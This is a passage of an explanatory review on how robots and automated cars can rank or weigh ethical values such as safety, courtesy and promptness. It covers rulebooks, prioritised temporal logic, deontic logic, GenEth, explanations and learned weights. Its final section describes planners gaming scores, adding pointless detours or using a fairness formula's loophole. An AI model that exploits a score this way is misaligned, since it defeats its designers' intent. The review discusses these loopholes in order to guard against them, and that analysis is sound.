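*ScenicRules* gives each of 19 driving rules its own violation score, separate from the error value, and sorts the rules into seven groups so that a designer can reorder whole groups at once. The researchers used five of the groups to predict which of two drives people had preferred in data collected by Helou and colleagues. The rulebook's predictions matched the majority preference 80.9% of the time. A typical annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

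Choosing a separate priority order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, but part of that gain is expected because the researchers picked each order to fit the same preferences it was scored on. In one scenario, pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order put clearance above predictable driving, so the rulebook ranked swerving away as better, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. The researchers suggest that people did not blame the car for the small gap because the pedestrians had caused it. Strict priority adds to the problem because even a tiny gain in clearance justifies an abrupt manoeuvre.

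Strict priority causes a similar difficulty with exceptions to the law. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, a ranking creates exceptions automatically, since a car may break a traffic law to obey a more important ethical rule. The survey compares this to the legal defence of necessity, which excuses a breach that prevents a greater harm. But if the rules are graded and priority is strict, the car may break the law even when the harm it prevents is no greater than the harm it causes, or is too small to notice.

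### Priorities when outcomes are uncertain

*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) ranks temporal goals for a robot whose actions may go wrong, whereas each plan so far has had a known outcome. It adds two connectives to LTLf. An ordered disjunction means "the first if possible, otherwise the second", and a prioritised conjunction means that both parts matter but the first matters more.

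Every formula has a number of grades. A plain LTLf formula has one, an ordered disjunction has the sum of its parts' grades, and a prioritised conjunction has their product. A history that satisfies the formula gets a rank, with 1 the best:

- For an ordered disjunction, the rank is the history's rank on the first part. If the history fails the first part, it is the rank on the second part plus the number of grades in the first.
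- For a prioritised conjunction, a history with ranks *i* and *j* on the two parts gets *n*(*i* − 1) + *j*, where *n* is the number of grades in the second part.

The dissatisfaction score is the rank divided by one more than the number of grades, or 1 if the history does not satisfy the formula. Suppose the delivery robot should never use its horn within 20 metres of the theatre, or failing that never within five. Less importantly, it should arrive within five minutes, or failing that within ten. The formula has four grades:

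| Horn never used within | Arrival within | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 5 minutes | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 metres | 10 minutes | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5 metres | 5 minutes | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 metres | 10 minutes | 4 | 0.8 |
| any other history | | none | 1 |

The first four rows are in strict priority order, because one grade of safety is worth *n* and promptness can change the rank by at most *n* − 1. But Li and colleagues choose the behaviour with the lowest expected score, so promptness can still outweigh safety when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a slow plan always takes between five and ten minutes and has a 50% chance of keeping the horn silent within 20 metres. A fast plan always arrives within five minutes but has a 40% chance of keeping the horn silent within that distance. Neither plan ever uses the horn within five metres. The slow plan averages 0.6 and the fast one 0.44, so the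 robot takes the fast one. In this example, a certain gain of one grade in promptness outweighs any drop of less than 50 percentage points in the chance of full safety.

A total failure on the lesser value also cancels success on the greater one. A robot that keeps its horn silent but arrives after 11 minutes scores 1, the same as a robot that sounds its horn beside the operating table. The designer can prevent this by adding "true" as a last alternative for promptness, so that every history satisfies the promptness part to some grade.

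Li and colleagues tried the method on simulated grids of 64 cells, where the robot sometimes slipped sideways and could fall into holes. In the first test, its goal was to reach region b or, failing that, region a or c. From most starting cells, it reached b more often, and a or c less often, than a robot that treated the three regions as equally good. Each plan took at most a tenth of a second to compute. In another test, a blocked path made the lower-priority part of a formula impossible to satisfy from one corner, and the value of starting there fell to zero. The tests show that the method can follow a ranking, but none of the goals was ethical, so they don't answer the two objections above about whether an ethical ranking should work this way.

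### From scores to obligations

A ranking orders plans from better to worse, but a hospital may also want to know what the robot must do and what it may do. If only the best plan is permissible and scores are fine-grained, one plan usually scores slightly higher than the rest, so even its trivial details, such as which side of the corridor to use, become obligatory. If every plan above some threshold is permissible, the robot must do only what all those plans have in common. This leaves it some choice, but a tiny difference in score can decide whether a plan is permitted, and nothing is permitted when every plan falls short.

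Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, derive obligations differently, using the philosopher John Horty's logic of dominance act utilitarianism. Each history has a numerical value, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible after the robot takes it. One action dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in some cases. The robot ought to ensure whatever is true in every history of every undominated action. It has permission to ensure something if it has no obligation to ensure the opposite.

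Suppose the values for the delivery robot depend on how fast the person in the corridor moves:

| Action | Person moves at once | Person moves slowly |
|---|---|---|
| ask | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| horn | 0.6 | 0.51 |

Neither action dominates the other, so the robot may use its horn. If the last number were 0.49, asking would be better in both cases and the robot would have an obligation not to use the horn. A small change in a number can therefore change an obligation in this logic too, but only if it changes the order of the results. A designer with a finite list of possible histories could number them in order of priority, without deciding how much courtesy a given amount of safety is worth.

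The logic can also limit the comparison to histories in which some condition holds. This gives conditional obligations, such as what the robot ought to do if it has already annoyed someone. The logic does not use probabilities, so in the table the robot may use its horn even if people nearly always move at once.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. Under those rules a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. The logic shows that this allows a car to help cause a crash between two others, for example by braking repeatedly. Under an early version of the right-of-way rule, a car that could not help moving forward, perhaps because it was sliding on a wet road, had the absurd obligation to make everybody else give way. The researchers rewrote the rule and built a program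 that checks whether a car's controller has a given obligation.

Their simplest version of "do not hit someone from behind" stops applying once a collision is inevitable, because the car can no longer ensure that it avoids one. Degrees matter most at that point, because the car can still hit the other car more slowly. The logic then supports an obligation to brake only if the designer has given slower collisions a higher value.

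The following table compares these approaches, using plans A, B and C where they apply:

| Approach | Choice | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict priority on exact scores | A | consistency, and no trade against safety | almost all influence of the lower levels |
| tolerance between pairs | none, since each plan loses to another | indifference to tiny differences | a consistent ranking |
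| within 0.05 of the safest plan | B, or C if A is unavailable | a limit on the safety lost in one choice | independence from plans not chosen |
| fixed bands | A or B, depending on the boundaries | a consistent ranking | smoothness, because of the boundaries |
| weighted sum | A or C, depending on the weight | smoothness and consistency | strict priority, unless scores move in large enough steps |
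| floor of 0.85, then courtesy | B | the minimum | differences in safety above the minimum |
| rulebook with the same floor | B | the minimum, and degrees below it | influence of the lower rules when every plan is in breach |
| expected dissatisfaction score | depends on the grades | strict priority between certain outcomes that satisfy the formula | strict priority between risky plans |
| dominance act utilitarianism | any undominated action | freedom to choose, with no need for exact values | how much better one result is, and how likely |

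## Where would the numbers come from, and who could check them?

A hospital that wanted to express its robot's values in degrees would need someone to supply the scores and someone to check them. How much those people have to know depends on whether the calculation uses the sizes of the scores or only their order.

### What the numbers must mean

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of measurement scales in 1946. On an ordinal scale, such as "poor, fair, good, excellent", only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as minutes or numbers of toys, also has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. A measurement and its moral importance can be on different scales. For example, a ten-minute delay is twice as long as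 a five-minute delay, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose a panel rates two plans in words. Plan A has excellent safety and poor courtesy, and plan B is fair on both. A designer then turns the words into numbers in one of two ways, both of which keep the order:

| Poor, fair, good, excellent | Average of A | Average of B | Minimum of A | Minimum of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
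| 0, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

A ranks higher by average under the first numbering and B under the second, although the panel's opinion has not changed. B ranks higher by minimum both times. The same score remains the minimum or maximum after any rescaling that preserves order. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) uses this fact to replace scores with logarithms, which simplifies the calculations.

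Taking the minimum still requires a single ordering of the grades across all the values. If the designer used the first numbering for safety and the second for courtesy, a plan with fair safety and excellent courtesy would score 0.3, and a plan with the grades reversed would score 0.6. If the designer used either numbering for both values, the two plans would tie. Somebody therefore has to judge whether fair safety is as bad as fair courtesy, just as metres and decibels had to be put on a common scale.

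Averaging the scores requires shared units, so that a gain of 0.1 in safety is worth a known gain in courtesy. It doesn't require a shared zero, because adding a constant to every safety score raises every plan's average by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Multiplying the scores requires a true zero for each value but no shared unit, since doubling every safety score doubles every product. Strict priority requires the least information, only an order within each value and a ranking of the values.

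### Degrees from ethicists

One source of numbers is a panel of experts. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns an ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree. The ethicists name the relevant duties and give each action a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. They also say which of two actions is better.

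In one of the paper's domains, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. The program subtracts the degrees of the worse action from those of the better one:

| Situation | Better action | Difference in staying in lane | Difference in respect for the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver changes lanes to avoid an object | leave the driver in control | 0 | +2 |
| The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | +2 | −2 |

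The program starts with a principle that accepts every comparison, including the wrong ones. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the principle rejects every wrong comparison. If this also rejects a correct one, the program adds an alternative clause that accepts it. After these two cases, one action is preferable to another if it does better at staying in lane, or if it does no more than slightly worse on either duty.

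The five-clause principle derived from six cases still has gaps. One clause makes an action preferable if it is better at staying in lane, and another if it is better at preventing imminent harm to people, with no other condition in either clause. If a car must either stay in its lane and hit someone or leave the lane and miss them, each action is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle.

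GenEth's principles were tested against the answers of five ethicists in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to ask a patient to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Each ethicist answered 28 questions, and 123 of the 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. Most of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question. However, about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (about 85%).

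The test compared choices of action, so it does not show whether other ethicists would have assigned the same degrees. A more basic objection is that an answer can match the experts' and still be wrong. *A Lesson From AI* (Wright, 2022) summarises a paper by Génova and others whose title denies that ethics is "an imitation game".

### Designers, users and instruments

A designer can also simply choose the numbers. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) gives every action and fact a positive, negative or zero utility. In its version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. The five people's deaths count as −5 and their survival as +5, while the one person's death counts as −1 and survival as +1. Pulling the lever therefore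 has a total utility of 4, and doing nothing has a total of −4.

Two of the paper's ethical principles need only the signs of the utilities. The deontological principle forbids plans that contain a bad action, and the do-no-harm principle forbids plans that cause a bad fact. The utilitarian principle adds the utilities up, so it also needs their sizes. A designer who is confident only about which actions and facts are good and which are bad can therefore use the first two principles but not the third.

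Users can supply numbers about their own preferences, such as the garment scores used by the robot that opens the curtains. This works for modesty, which mainly concerns the user. It works less well for the delivery robot, because the person startled by the horn is usually a passer-by who never chose a setting.

Sensor readings are the easiest numbers to check, since a technician can compare a distance sensor's readings with a tape measure. If calibration shows that the sensor is accurate to 5 centimetres, a planner should not prefer one plan to another for a single centimetre of extra clearance. Even a perfect sensor, though, could not measure how much a given distance matters ethically.

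### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to put a number on either. Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn a ranking from such answers, without using numbers, in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. For each pair of event sequences, the person says that one is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable.

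The method groups sequences that are equally good according to the answers and works out which groups rank above others. It then builds an automaton, a diagram of states that a sequence passes through as events occur. The first version has a separate branch wherever two sequences diverge. The method then merges states one pair at a time, rejecting any merge that would put sequences of different ranks in the same state. The finished automaton can also rank sequences that nobody has compared.

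Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of answers is computationally hard, since deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete. Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm nevertheless recovers the correct automaton in polynomial time if the answers cover enough of the right comparisons. They tested it on a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The true ranking had four grades, two of them incomparable. For each sample size, they generated ten random samples and counted how often the algorithm recovered the ranking exactly:

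| Sequences in the sample | Each compared with a third of the sample | Each compared with half of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 700 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A computer generated all the answers from the true ranking, so they contained no mistakes. Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 28 hours. Rahmani and Fu plan to let the algorithm choose which questions to ask, which should reduce the number of comparisons. Only exact matches counted as successes, so some of the failed samples may have produced nearly correct rankings.

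Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay instead learn weights for signal temporal logic, which scores a plan by its margins. They multiply each requirement's margin at each moment by a positive weight before taking minimums and maximums, and look for the weights that match the most answers. Because a positive weight cannot turn a violation into a success, a plan that satisfies the whole formula always ranks above one that violates it, whatever the user prefers.

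This guarantee is weaker in a moral conflict, where every plan violates something. If one plan comes 0.2 metres too close to a patient and another falls short on courtesy by 0.2, both have negative scores. If courtesy has the larger weight, the plan that endangers the patient ranks higher. To prevent this, the designer has to put safety at a separate priority level.

The choice of formula also limits what the learner can find. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, take a formula that joins two requirements with "and", and four plans that satisfy both. If the requirements are safety and courtesy, the plans' margins are:

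| Plan | Safety margin | Courtesy margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Changing the weights can produce only six of the 24 possible rankings of four plans. The paper reports seven because its list includes two impossible rankings and omits a possible one. No weights put both extreme plans, 1 and 4, above both moderate ones. If the designer writes the same formula twice, joined by "or", and gives each copy its own weights, all 24 rankings become possible. The formula's true-or-false meaning stays the same, so someone checking only that would not notice the difference.

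### Explaining a choice

Grandi and colleagues argue that their planner's choices are easy to explain because, whenever one plan beats another, a single value or set of values decides between them. At morality level 3, the delivery robot could say that it asked the person to move because the horn would have annoyed them, and avoiding annoyance ranks above arriving on time. A nurse can follow this without seeing a number, and can dispute the facts or the ranking. Grandi and colleagues claim this only for comparisons between two plans, and accept that explaining why a plan was chosen at all is harder.

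When a robot chooses by weighting several values, usually no single value determines the choice. In the earlier choice between using the horn and asking, with a discount factor of 0.9 and one sixth of the weight on quietness, the horn scores 0.675 and asking scores 0.659. An honest explanation would be that, compared with asking, the horn gained 0.183 on promptness and lost 0.167 on quietness. To check this, the nurse would need to know the weights and the discounting function, and why they were chosen.

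A more useful explanation gives the weight at which the decision would change. Here, the robot would have asked if quietness had more than about 18% of the weight. Scores that use only minimums and maximums are easier to explain, because one requirement at one moment determines the result. The robot could report that its score came from passing too close to a patient outside the lift. GenEth can identify the clause that decided between two actions and the training cases behind it, so an ethicist can check whether those cases resemble the new one.

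Krarup and colleagues tested whether people learn anything from automatically generated explanations. Their system finds the facts that make a plan permissible or impermissible under a given principle. If a user asks why the robot did not do something else, the system builds a plan that includes the user's suggestion and explains why each plan is permissible or impermissible.

The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of the 245 who took between three and 30 minutes. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the trolley problem, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Some of the explanations also covered the alternative action. Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on a second case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge. Those who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely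 to approve of pushing him than did those who had read an explanation based on either of the other principles. Explanations that covered the alternative were not significantly more effective.

People can therefore pick up a simple principle from a sentence or two, at least for two closely related dilemmas. But the utilitarian explanation was only that saving five lives is better than saving one. It involved no weighing of annoyance against minutes of delay, so the study gives little reason to expect that people could predict what a robot using such weights would do.

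### When people disagree

Averaging several people's ratings requires the units to be the same across people as well as across values. If one nurse rates each blast of the horn 2 out of 10 and another rates it 6, they may disagree about the horn or just use the scale differently.

Asking people to compare plans avoids this problem, but the majority's preferences can form a circle. Suppose a nurse ranks three plans A, B, C, a surgeon ranks them B, C, A, and a patient ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Rahmani and Fu's method cannot fit a ranking to these majority preferences. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay's method can still find weights that match as many answers as possible, but it ignores the remaining answers, even if they all come from the patient.

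Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They add that people can use GenEth to find out whether a disagreement concerns the relevant duties, their degrees or their relative weights. This distinction is useful because measuring the noise in the corridor may settle a disagreement about degrees but will not settle one about weights. But a robot cannot always avoid a disputed decision, because if it stops to wait for instructions, the blood arrives late, which is one of the outcomes in dispute.

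### False precision

A score of 0.675 looks more exact than 0.659, but nobody can say whether quietness deserves 16% or 19% of the weight, and the robot's choice changes between them. One reply is sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain numbers to see whether the choice changes. Another is to use intervals instead of single numbers:

| Weight on quietness | Score for the horn | Score for asking | Result |
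|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0.69 to 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.65 | use the horn |
| 10% to 25% | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.69 | no verdict |

The first result looks secure with a discount factor of 0.9, but with 0.95 the tipping point falls to 11%, which is inside the interval. The analysis therefore has to vary the discounting function as well as the weight. When the intervals overlap, the designer should treat the comparison as undecided, not as a tie. If a lower-ranked value were used to break the tie, the circular preferences caused by a fixed tolerance could return.

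Learned weights can be misleading in the same way. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay trained their system on three Formula 1 races at Monza and used it to predict the order of the cars in a fourth. When they included cars that failed to start or finish, it ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly in both the training races and the new one. Without the requirement about lap times, it ordered 90.2% correctly in the training races but only 64.7% in the new race. The weights also depended on which cars the researchers included. Lap times had the most weight when they included cars that failed to start or finish, but starting position did when they left those cars out. If a hospital learned weights from one ward's answers, it should test them on another ward before treating them as a measure of what matters to patients.

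A third reply is to use only as many grades as people can defend. GenEth starts with degrees from −1 to 1. If the ethicists give opposite verdicts to two cases with identical degrees, they must either name another relevant duty or widen the range. Each extra grade then marks a distinction that someone needed to make. Coarse grades still have abrupt boundaries, but people can argue about whether a breach was slight or serious, while a value like 0.675 is hard to argue about.

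### Scores that a planner can exploit

A score that seems reasonable for ordinary plans can fail when a planner tries to maximise it. For example, a planner maximising the averaged robustness score described earlier would add a pointless detour after coming too close to someone, because a longer run reduces the breach's effect on the average.

True-or-false formulas can have similar loopholes. The childcare robot could satisfy the formula for equal shares by letting Adam keep every toy all day and moving half of them to Beth just before the end. Unlike a formula, which gives no further reward once a plan satisfies it, a graded score can keep rewarding more extreme plans. Capping the score, as suggested earlier for clearance from people, reduces this incentive.

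Checking the score on typical plans is not enough, because the search may find unusual ones. In a navigation test by Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, the system learned from comparisons of five pairs of routes, which came from randomly chosen weights. It then built a new route to maximise the learned score. Reversing one of the five answers produced a visibly different route, and the test did not check whether people preferred the new route to the old ones. A hospital could check this by showing staff the highest-scoring plans before the robot carries them out, and correcting the score whenever they reject one.
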